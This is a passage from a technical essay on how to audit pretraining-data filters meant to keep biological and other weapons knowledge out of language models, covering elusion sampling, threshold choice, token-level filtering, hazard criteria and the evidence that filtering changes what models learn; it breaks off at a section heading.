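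The tester must also fix the number of samples in advance. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in legal review called "accept on zero". A review team samples the unread documents and stops if it finds nothing relevant. Otherwise it resumes the search and later draws a new sample. Repeating the test makes it too easy to pass, because sooner or later a sample will be clean by luck. Suppose a hazard filter has a 5% chance of passing each test, and its builders make changes after each failure that don't help. After ten attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is 40%.

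### Reading fewer documents

Stratified sampling can reduce the cost. The tester divides the kept documents into groups, or strata, according to how likely they are to include misses, then takes a random sample from each and reads a larger share of the suspicious ones. If stratum $s$ has $N_s$ documents and the tester finds $r_s$ hazardous ones among the $n_s$ sampled, the estimated number of misses is

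$$\widehat{FN} = \sum_s N_s \, \frac{r_s}{n_s} .$$

Suppose a second model scores all 375 million kept documents and the tester puts the top 1%, or 3.75 million, into a suspicious stratum. If every miss is in that stratum, an overall limit of 375 misses allows 1 miss per 10,000 documents there. Finding no misses in a sample of 30,000 documents from the stratum would be enough to show that the filter meets the limit, and this sample is a hundredth of the size needed before.

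The saving depends entirely on every miss being in the smaller stratum. The other stratum has more than 371 million documents. If the tester reads 10,000 of them and finds nothing hazardous, the 95% upper limit on misses in that stratum is about 111,000, which is more than the 41,000 hazardous documents in the whole corpus. To lower that limit to 375, the tester would again have to read about three million documents. If the second model ranks documents badly, the estimate is still unbiased because the tester samples every stratum at random, but the tester then has no grounds for reading so few documents from the large stratum.

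The test therefore depends heavily on how the tester forms the strata. For the filter of O'Brien and colleagues, an obvious suspicious stratum would be documents with exactly one blocklist term. But a hazardous page written in informal language, with no blocklist terms, would fall among the documents the tester hardly reads. A model trained on different examples, or a list of websites that biosecurity experts consider worrying, would be more likely to flag such pages as suspicious.

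### Who decides what counts as a miss

Both methods depend on labels, and experts disagree about how to label documents. Grossman and Cormack report that if one subject-matter expert judged a whole collection and was scored against a second expert's independent judgements, the first would be expected to achieve about 65% recall and 65% precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach about 75%. These figures concern relevance in document searches, and biologists with detailed hazard criteria may agree more often. But if reviewers in an elusion test recognised only 65% of the hazardous documents they read, the tester would need a sample of 4.6 million documents instead of three million. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 1 harmless document in 10,000 would also produce 300 false alarms in three million, so a second expert would have to check every flag.

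Reviewers should also not know what the filter decided. Grossman and Cormack say that when reviewers know or can guess the earlier decision, nobody can put a limit on the resulting error. Every document in an elusion test is one the filter kept, so a reviewer might well presume it is harmless. Mixing in some removed documents without marking them would help.

Labelling errors distort measured recall most when the labeller misses the same documents as the filter. Suppose a filter catches 800 of 1,000 hazardous documents, and a labeller recognises only 850 of the 1,000. If the labeller's 150 errors are unrelated to the filter's, they affect caught and missed documents in the same proportion. The test set then has 680 documents that the filter caught and 170 that it missed, so measured recall is 80%, which is correct. If the filter also missed all 150, the test set has 800 caught documents and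 50 missed ones, and measured recall is 94%.

In the extreme case, the filter's own classifier labels the test data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about one billion parameters while suppressing medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A single classifier ranked web documents by medical content. They used its scores both to choose which documents to remove from training and to label held-out test documents as medical or general. They caution that these test sets "may share blind spots with training-data selection". To partly compensate, they also tested on outside material such as PubMed articles and medical exam questions, which they describe as complementary but not exhaustive.

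Glarou and Jaggi measured what the models had learned, not the filter's recall. Using the same labels to measure recall would have given 100%, because every held-out document that counted as medical scored high enough for the filter to remove it. A medical document that the classifier missed would have stayed in the training data and could have counted as general text in the test.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided this for the papers, whose labels came from WMDP. Their web labels are less independent. Llama 3.3 70B proposed the blocklist's terms and labelled the web documents in both the second-stage classifier's training set and the test set. If Llama fails to recognise some kind of hazardous page, the classifier may learn the same error, which will then count as correct under the test labels. Having biologists label a few hundred web pages without seeing Llama's answers could show how often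 this happens, provided that some of those pages come from the 91.58% that the blocklist never flagged.

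## Where the removal threshold is set

A recall figure describes a hazard classifier at one threshold, and changing the threshold can make the same classifier a stricter or more lenient filter.

### One classifier at two thresholds

O'Brien and colleagues used their ModernBERT classifier at two thresholds, 0.0105 for the weak filter and 0.5 for an "extra-weak" version. They deliberately did little tuning, to avoid overfitting, and settled on 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents. The strong filter uses only the blocklist, so it behaves as if the threshold were zero.

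The paper's table of filtering results leaves out the extra-weak model, but a model card, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, includes it:

| Filter | Threshold | Annealing documents removed | WMDP-Bio score | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Extra-weak | 0.5 | 2.02% | 33.70% | 55.83% |
| Weak | 0.0105 | 4.96% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Strong | blocklist only | 9.36% | 29.90% | 55.53% |

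For each filtered model in the table, the same filter was applied to both the pretraining and annealing data. The weak model in the table therefore differs from the paper's main weak-filter model, whose pretraining data was filtered only with the blocklist. The WMDP-Bio score averages two versions of the test that make it harder to guess the answer from the wording of the options.

The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering at 0.5 removed 41% of that margin, and filtering at 0.0105 removed 62%. The lower threshold did not clearly reduce scores on the general benchmarks. EleutherAI lists only one model per setting, so chance could explain the small gap between the weak and strong filters. The 3.2-point gap between the two thresholds is larger and appears in both versions of the test.

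At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Llama's labels imply removing about 1%, though not necessarily the same documents. The lower threshold also removes many documents that the classifier scores as probably harmless.

### What a threshold implies about costs

Suppose that a document's score $p$ is an accurate probability that it is hazardous. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Keeping the document has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, and removing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$. Removal is cheaper when

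$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M} = \tau , \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C_M}{C_F} = \frac{1-\tau}{\tau} .$$

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.0105 makes sense if a miss is about 94 times as bad. ModernBERT's scores may not be accurate probabilities, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't derive their threshold this way, so 94 is only a rough guide to how differently the two thresholds weigh a miss.

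Builders rarely write down a cost ratio. They usually follow a simpler rule, which implies one.

Under the maximum-F1 rule, the builder tries many thresholds on labelled documents and keeps the one with the highest F1. This choice implies how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, and that ratio depends on how good the classifier is, not on how dangerous the text is. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of documents removed and the number that are hazardous. Removing one more document that has probability $p$ of being hazardous adds $2p$ to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises only if $p$ is more than half the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best F1. If the best F1 is 0.9, the threshold is 0.45 and a miss counts 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. If the best F1 is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 and a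 miss counts three times as much.

A builder can instead fix the share of data to remove, such as the highest-scoring 5%. This limits how much harmless text the filter removes, but not how much hazardous text it misses. If 3% of a corpus is hazardous and the filter removes 2%, recall cannot exceed 67%, however good the classifier is. How heavily the threshold implicitly weighs a miss therefore depends on how much hazardous text the corpus contains. The advantage is that a verifier can confirm the share removed from attested document counts before and after filtering, without any labels.

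With a recall floor, the builder picks the highest threshold at which the filter still catches a required share of the labelled hazardous documents, such as 95%. This limits misses but not false alarms, so a poor classifier can meet the floor by removing a large part of the corpus. The floor holds only for text like the labelled documents.

Anthropic chose its threshold by a different route, weighing the loss of harmful capabilities against the loss of harmless ones.

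The rules can disagree widely. Suppose that a classifier scores 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Documents removed | Hazardous ones among them | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 45% | 90% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 90 | 90% | 45% | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 98 | 98% | 11% | 0.20 |

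Of these four thresholds, 0.5 has the highest F1 and leaves 25 hazardous documents in the training data. Removing 2% of the corpus means using a threshold of 0.1, which leaves 10. Requiring at least 95% recall means using 0.01, which leaves 2. Moving from 0.5 to 0.01 removes 23 more hazardous documents and 777 more harmless ones, or about 34 harmless documents for each additional hazardous one. A developer who thinks missing a hazardous document is more than 34 times as bad as removing a harmless one should prefer 0.01 to 0.5, although its F1 is far lower.

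### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter can also score individual tokens and remove only the hazardous ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared this with removing whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. Models of this size are too weak to show dangerous capabilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology.

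To label single tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some with a recognisable meaning. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running this over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. Its F1 was 0.894 on web text. A second classifier, for whole documents, was trained on labels from the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and reached 0.941. In the main experiments, both classifiers used the threshold that maximised F1.

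Token filtering took two forms. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. If a filtered model needs compute $C_f$ to reach a given loss on medical papers, and an unfiltered model needs only $C_u$, the slowdown is $C_f / C_u$. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

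The researchers used compute-optimal training, which needs compute roughly proportional to the square of a model's size. That implies the token-filtered model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. A 22-million-parameter model is smaller than any in the study, so the figure of 7,000 presumably depends on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models. The figure is safer to treat as "thousands" than as a precise measurement.

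Other tests gave a similar ranking. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance, but their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine did not drop noticeably. The difference was clearer when the models answered health questions in their own words. In one place the paper reports that token filtering reduced correctness tenfold, and in another, up to twentyfold. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, one model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

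Token filtering does better because medical text is spread thinly over many documents. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. The document classifier removed 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in these were medical, so document filtering discarded a lot of harmless text and still left medical passages elsewhere. To check that token filtering's advantage didn't depend on one threshold, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50% in 521-million-parameter models. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently harmed performance on biology less.

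The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text. They compared filtering with RMU, which suppresses knowledge after training. Recovering the knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Token removal also made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. The resulting model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did and rarely refused ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

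Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. An execution claim that covers only the later part of a corpus could therefore be true even if the filter achieves little.

### How much classifier errors matter

To simulate worse classifiers, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped a random share of them, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and the share of flipped labels is $r$, the new error rate is

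$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a) .$$

With no flips, the error rate was 11%, since $a$ was 0.89. Flipping 5% of the labels raised it to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering significantly less effective. At high error rates, where the filter was already weak, further errors made less difference.

Random flips only roughly model real mistakes. They leave a few medical tokens in nearly every medical document, whereas a real classifier may handle most topics well and miss one almost completely. The average slowdown could then look good even though the model had fully learned the missed topic, which might be the one that matters for a hazard filter.

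A lower threshold can compensate for a classifier's errors. In another experiment, the researchers moved the threshold of the same classifier to remove progressively more tokens. At any given size, models trained with more aggressive filters performed worse on all subjects. But as models grew, these filters came closer to the desired combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. The researchers suggest that a very aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains.

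Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can be an effective filter if its builders set it for very high recall and have enough pretraining compute. Their evidence is indirect because they varied the threshold of their best classifier, not a bad one. The largest model they trained in this experiment also had only 521 million parameters, while their argument is about models that can grow without limit.

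Classifier quality still matters when the amount of removed text is fixed. Among several classifiers with F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.89 on web text, each set to remove exactly 20% of tokens, the better ones filtered more effectively. A builder with a worse classifier therefore has to remove more harmless text, or use more compute, to get the same result.

Fine-grained labels were less important, since token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Token classifiers could also outperform the weaker classifier that had labelled their training data, but document classifiers could not. This could help in a field like biosecurity, where expert labels are scarce.

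It is uncertain how far any of this extends to frontier models. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes less effective again at larger scales, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. In that case, extra compute would make those missed examples more harmful instead of making up for a poor classifier.

### Why F1 is a poor test for an auditor

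An auditor who sees a low F1 should check whether false alarms or misses caused it. In the invented example, the filter with an F1 of 0.20 scored low because of false alarms. It missed 2 hazardous documents, while the filter with an F1 of 0.75 missed 25.

A high F1 doesn't show that a filter works, either. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 than their token classifier, yet it produced a slowdown more than 200 times smaller. The two scores measure different tasks, sorting documents and sorting tokens, and neither measures what the model learns.

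F1 also depends on the mix of test documents. A filter that catches 90% of hazardous documents and wrongly removes 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 on a test set with equal numbers of each. On a corpus in which 1% of documents are hazardous, the same filter has an F1 of 0.26. Similarly, the F1 of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist fell from 0.73 to 0.61 when they added web documents to the test set, although it missed the same 194 documents both times. An auditor learns more from recall and the false-alarm rate, reported separately at the developer's threshold.

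### What a checkable disclosure contains

A threshold on its own tells an outsider very little. A setting of 0.0105 could be strict for one classifier and lax for another, and retraining a classifier can change what the same number does. A checkable disclosure would need at least these items:

| Item | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| The threshold for each stage and each training phase | Confirm that the attestation covers the same numbers |
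| A hash of the classifier's weights | Confirm that the threshold belongs to this classifier |
| The scoring unit (token, chunk or document) and the rule for combining chunk scores | Reproduce the decision on any document |
| The share of documents and tokens removed in each phase, and any replacements | Compare it with attested counts |
| The rule used to choose the threshold | See which errors the developer set out to limit |
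| Recall and false-alarm rate at that threshold, with a description of the test set | Repeat the test, or run it on other documents |

The developer should also state whether it chose the threshold on the same documents it used to measure recall. If it lowered the threshold until the filter caught 95% of a particular set, the filter will tend to do worse on new documents, so the recall figure has to come from a separate set.

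O'Brien and colleagues give most of this information for their weak filter, including the threshold, the share of annealing documents removed and how they combined chunk scores. But they report recall only for the blocklist, so readers cannot compare the whole filter's recall at thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.5. They also say that none of the commercial developers that had mentioned filtering by August 2025 gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

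## Whether the filter looks for the right material

Recall is measured against labels based on the hazard criteria. A filter can keep a dangerous document for two reasons. The classifier may give a low score to a document that meets the criteria, or the criteria may describe the wrong material, so that even a classifier that applies them perfectly keeps the document. Testers who label documents by the same criteria will catch the first kind of error but not the second, so high recall is not evidence of safety if the criteria are wrong.

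### A medical filter that overlooks animals

Suppose a developer wants to keep knowledge of how to treat infected wounds out of a model, and defines medical text as text about diagnosing and treating human patients. The corpus has 1,000 documents that teach wound care, 700 about people and 300 about dogs, horses and cattle. The filter removes 686 of the 700 and none of the 300. The developer measures a recall of 98%, because veterinary documents don't count as medical. The model still trains on 314 documents about wound care, 14 that the classifier missed and 300 that the definition left out.

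In general, let $c$ be the share of truly hazardous documents that the criteria cover, $R$ the filter's recall on those, and $u$ the share of the uncovered ones that it happens to remove anyway. Its recall on everything hazardous is

$$R_{\text{true}} = cR + (1-c)\,u ,$$

which here is $0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0$, or 68.6%. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 70%. Adding animals to the definition, with no improvement in the classifier, could raise it to 98%. A tester can estimate $R$ from labelled documents. Estimating $c$ takes a list of hazardous documents from somebody who did not use the criteria to compile it.

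Criteria can also be too broad. If the definition included hospital parking rules, the filter would delete them and the tester would count each deletion as correct, so measuring precision wouldn't reveal the problem either.

Real definitions have such gaps. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exam questions they later used to test their models. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, and excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. This is reasonable for an experiment on whether filtering works, since the filter and the test should cover the same subject. It would be a weakness in a safety filter, because a test that shaped the definition is unlikely to reveal what the definition leaves out.

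### Criteria that builders have used

O'Brien and colleagues took their criteria largely from WMDP's collection of papers. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote all 4,157 questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous information. The benchmark's developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material, so the most dangerous information is deliberately missing.

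A builder who uses these papers as labels assumes that hazardous text resembles harmless text on related topics. This is plausible for laboratory methods but less so for a page about getting past a supplier's checks, which might contain hardly any virology. The collection may also lean towards viruses. O'Brien and colleagues print a sample question for each of WMDP-Bio's six topics, and at least four of the six questions are about viruses. A filter trained on such labels could flag virology as the hazard and be less sensitive to text about bacteria or toxins.

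A filter's criteria can also take the form of a written constitution. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes on his weblog Anthropic's description of a constitution that sets out categories of permitted and restricted content, which then guide a language model in generating training examples for a classifier. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers applied this idea to pretraining data. They used a constitution on CBRN weapons both to fine-tune a small classifier and to prompt a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, directly. The paper refers readers to an example constitution in earlier work and does not include the constitution they used.

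People can read and amend a constitution, which they can't do with 24,453 papers. But it contains only what its writers thought of, and somebody still has to check it against some other source. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated harmful ones by having a version of Claude without refusal training answer WMDP questions, and harmless ones by having Claude answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They also used WMDP questions to test the trained models. If WMDP omits a hazard, neither the generated documents nor the model test could show that the constitution omits it too.

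The prompted classifier had the highest F1 (0.96) on these synthetic documents, but using it as a second filtering step did not reduce the trained model's harmful knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones, or that the definition of harm may be too nuanced to convey in a prompt. If the second explanation is right, labelled examples contain information that the written rule leaves out.

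Chen and colleagues also compiled a list of named entities that they thought warranted extra caution, and scored each document by how densely these names occurred. They left this method out of the F1 comparison because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm. Density also depends on document length, so a 500-word news report with ten listed names scores 40 times as high as a 20,000-word thesis with the same ten names, although a reader is more likely to learn something from the thesis. Using the list alongside the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents.

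All these criteria are about subject matter, but a rule can instead depend on purpose. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes the full instructions for a classifier of conversations, which should answer "yes" if a conversation links biological agents to deliberate harm or gives actionable guidance for an attack, and "no" if the purpose is clearly medical, educational or defensive and there is no such guidance. The rule makes sense for conversations, where users often reveal what they want, but nobody can tell from a journal article who will read it. Even with both classifiers applying their criteria correctly, an article on how a flu virus spreads between mammals would pass this rule as medical research, while a filter built on WMDP's papers would probably remove it.

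### Experts who draw the line elsewhere

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of a clear definition of hazardous information is a major obstacle to good safeguards. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divides biology into three sets. They would exclude the narrowest set from training data. It includes topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens and evading the screening of DNA orders. They would open the middle set, which includes general methods of engineering viruses, to verified scientists. The third set is ordinary biology, which they think models should always discuss.

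Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts for the three sets, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and receive consensus approval. The prompts test whether a model refuses a question, so a filter builder would still have to turn the topics into labels for documents. Even so, the sets show that specialists disagree about what counts as hazardous. Reverse genetics is one of WMDP's topics, so O'Brien and colleagues' filter targets it, but many papers on it seem to belong in BioTIER's middle set.

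The results also suggest how a gap in criteria can go unnoticed. Marshall and colleagues gave the prompts to 52 models. The four best at refusing hazardous prompts, all versions of Claude, refused 94% to 96% of them. One theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered, and they answered up to 83% of the prompts on that theme. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Random classifier errors would not be concentrated on one topic across models from ten developers. More likely, the developers' criteria omit the topic or treat it as harmless, although the study did not test this and concerns refusals, not training data.

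### Text about a hazard and text that teaches one

The efficacy claim is about what a model can do, but the criteria above mostly select text by topic. A filter using them could remove a newspaper report that names a poison but teaches nothing useful, and keep a manual that teaches a necessary skill without mentioning weapons. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge as a proxy for text that improves medical ability, and that it will sometimes miss influential text or flag text with no influence. They recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them. Deleting every French document would not have prevented this.

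Labelling text by its effect is much harder than labelling it by subject. An expert can read a document and say what it is about, but its effect depends on what the model would have learned without it. If $A(D)$ is the test score of a model trained on corpus $D$, the influence of document $x$ is

$$I(x) = A(D) - A(D \setminus \{x\}) .$$

Measuring each document's influence on a skill directly means training another model for every document, with that document left out, and the result can still be misleading. If two documents contain the same procedure, deleting either one leaves the other, so each has an influence of about zero, even though deleting both might remove the skill. The Shapley value accounts for this overlap, but computing it exactly takes a training run for every subset of the corpus $D$, or $2^{|D|}$ runs.

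Data attribution methods approximate these effects. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present a software library for this purpose and cite earlier findings that neither the wording nor the meaning of a text reliably predicts its influence. They tested four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times to measure the actual effect of removing data. The predictions of MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects. For TrackStar, which scales best to large datasets, the correlation was 0.18. MAGIC is thus the method accurate enough for a hazard filter, but it is also the hardest to apply to a whole pretraining run.

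Quirke and colleagues also applied MAGIC to biosecurity. They fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's hazardous-side papers. MAGIC then scored each token by how much it helped the model answer WMDP-Bio questions. Retraining without the 10% most influential tokens raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

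This shows that attribution can find influential tokens, but not that it beats a subject classifier, which Quirke and colleagues did not include in the comparison. Attribution also still needs criteria, because somebody has to choose the test that defines $A$. If the test leaves out a hazard, text that teaches the hazard may get a low score.

Filtering by subject can still be useful, even though a text's subject doesn't fully predict its effect on a model. Rathi and Radford's filter greatly reduced medical ability, and they conclude that their proxy generally matched the true goal well. A builder who removes nearly everything on a subject will also remove most of the influential text, so the difference between subject and effect matters more when the filter's criteria are narrow.

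### Does removing only weapons text achieve much?

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company looked into filtering material on chemical and biological weapons out of pretraining data and decided against it. By his account, removing only text directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on a model's capabilities in those fields, and broader removal had mixed results. He thought better results would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that models would become much less useful to scientists. He added that models increasingly use tools to do their own research, so gaps in what they learned from training offer less protection than before.

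If Wei is right, a narrow definition of hazard misses much of what makes a model capable. That would be a serious problem for the proposal by Marshall and colleagues to exclude only a tiny, carefully defined part of biology. But Wei's post gave no figures and did not describe the criteria, the models or the tests.

In an online discussion of the post, a co-author of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, speaking personally, asked for these details. The co-author asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages, and whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones from neighbouring subjects. Such replacement had prevented most of the damage to general biology in the co-author's own project. The co-author also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones. To avoid hindering science, the co-author suggested training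 one filtered model for the public, then teaching a copy the missing material and offering that copy only to registered specialists. Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal.

Other participants disagreed about how to interpret the claim. One thought the main point was about tools. On this reading, even a perfect filter leaves dangerous knowledge available through a web search, so a developer needs other safeguards, and if those work the filter may be unnecessary. Another suggested that more capable models can infer the missing facts from what remains. A third replied that nobody had presented evidence of this. Participants also noted that the experiment by Chen and colleagues had given a more favourable impression.

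Wei's claim deserves some weight because he may have seen results that outsiders have not. But he also works on the safeguards that Anthropic chose instead, and nobody outside the company can check what he reports. The published evidence on scale is somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic tested GRAM, a method that puts dual-use knowledge into a removable module, on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched data filtering at every size, and removing the module made a bigger difference in larger models. However, frontier models are far larger than these and can look things up. A developer who removes only weapons text should therefore show that this narrow removal reduces the capability, since evidence from a broader filter doesn't establish that.

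### A nuclear classifier built without sharing secrets

The people who know best which information is dangerous may not be allowed to disclose it. In 2025, Anthropic described how it handled this problem when working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Their classifier screens conversations with Claude, not training data, but developers of a hazard filter could use the same procedure.

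NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that could be shared with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, each with an expected label of harmful or benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores agreed with the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. The process did not require NNSA to reveal classified information or Anthropic to hand over users' conversations.

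In preliminary tests on synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and got 3.8% of all prompts wrong, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. If there were 500 prompts, only about 135 were benign, and finding no false alarms among 135 prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.2%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final scores came from fresh prompts or from ones already used to refine the classifier.

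In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A later step that reviews several flagged conversations together recognised them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The false flags show that the synthetic prompts had not covered every kind of benign conversation. The prompts may also have missed some kinds of harmful conversation, but the classifier would not flag those, so nobody would review them.

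The criteria in this procedure are better supported than those in the other examples because the agency that knows the secrets wrote the indicators and checked the labels. However, its approval covers only the prompts it saw. A developer adapting the procedure to a hazard filter would generate synthetic documents instead of prompts. Chen and colleagues had trouble with synthetic documents, which is a reason to include real ones too.

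### Who can approve criteria, and what they can publish

For nuclear weapons, a government agency is the obvious judge, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. In biology much of it is published, so outside specialists can judge it too. They can say which knowledge would help an attacker, but how much useful science to give up for safety depends on values as well as expertise. A developer's own staff know the corpus best, but their employer gains from a model that is good at biology. It would be sensible for outside specialists to approve the criteria and for the developer to publish their names, their reasons and any dissent. The approval should be dated, because later research may make new topics hazardous.

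Publishing the criteria themselves is harder, since a precise list of the most dangerous topics could guide an attacker. Existing projects have drawn the line in different places:

| Criteria | Published | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Topics and questions | Hazardous-side biology papers, for registered users only; sensitive material, removed entirely |
| BioTIER | The three sets, with examples of their topics | The name of the theme that most models failed to refuse |
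| Anthropic's CBRN constitution | An example constitution and the classifiers' F1 scores | The constitution that the filter used and the list of named entities |
| NNSA's nuclear indicators | The procedure and the test scores | The indicators and the classified knowledge behind them |

A developer can safely publish more about what its filter should keep than about what it should remove. Ten of the 24 themes in BioTIER's harmless set lie close to the boundary with dangerous material, and they help show where that boundary is without describing anything beyond it. Outsiders could run such examples through a filter to check whether it removes too much, but they need someone with access to the secret criteria to check whether it removes too little. The developer can publish a commitment to the full criteria, and a cleared reviewer can then confirm that the developer made its labels using the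 document the reviewer approved.

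## Whether a filter that scores well changes the model

Even if a filter has sound criteria and high recall, a model can still learn the information its builders meant to exclude. The same facts may appear in documents that the criteria don't cover, or the model may infer them from related text. Glarou and Jaggi point out that every method of selecting training data, however fine-grained, is only a proxy for what the model will learn. The direct check is to train a model on the filtered corpus and test it.

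### Anthropic's best classifier made a poor second stage

Chen and colleagues also compared classifiers other than the three already described (a small fine-tuned model, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a list of named entities). One was FastText, which uses very little compute and takes only words and pairs of neighbouring words as input. Another used a "canary" model specialised in CBRN text, and flagged a document if the canary predicted its wording much better than an ordinary model did.

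On the synthetic test documents, the fine-tuned classifier had an F1 of 0.94 and the prompted classifier 0.96. The prompted classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written those documents, so the test may have favoured it. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and tried combining it with either the prompted classifier or the list of names. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence of precision but not of recall.

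They then pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Filtering normally shrinks a dataset, which could by itself make a model worse, so they drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool to give both the same number of examples. Besides the WMDP questions, they tested the models on harmless knowledge, using the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), the rest of MMLU, and tests of maths, code and prose.

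The model trained on the two-step filter's output did slightly better on the CBRN questions than the one trained on unfiltered data, even though the prompted classifier used as the second stage had a good F1 score. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents were unlike real ones. If so, a classifier that recognises Claude's answer to a WMDP question might not recognise the same facts in a forum thread.

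The two-step filter may also simply have removed less. If a document is removed only when both classifiers flag it, as in the pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, the second classifier can only reduce the number of documents removed. Chen and colleagues' wording suggests this arrangement, since they contrast a "2-step classifier" with "parallel flagging" with the list of names. Lowering the first classifier's threshold would not fully compensate, because the filter would still keep any document the second classifier failed to recognise.

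Removing less can't be the whole explanation, though, because a filter that removes too little should leave the model about where it was, not improve it. The small rise may be chance, or it may come from the documents that replaced the removed ones. Adding a second stage also need not make a filter much less effective. When O'Brien and colleagues used both stages throughout training, they removed about half as many annealing documents as with the blocklist alone, yet the two models scored almost the same on their harder multiple-choice test, 35.25% and 35.37%. The effect depends on which documents the second classifier puts back. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by training a model with the fine-tuned classifier alone, set to remove as much text as the two-step filter did.

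### How 2.9 points become 33%

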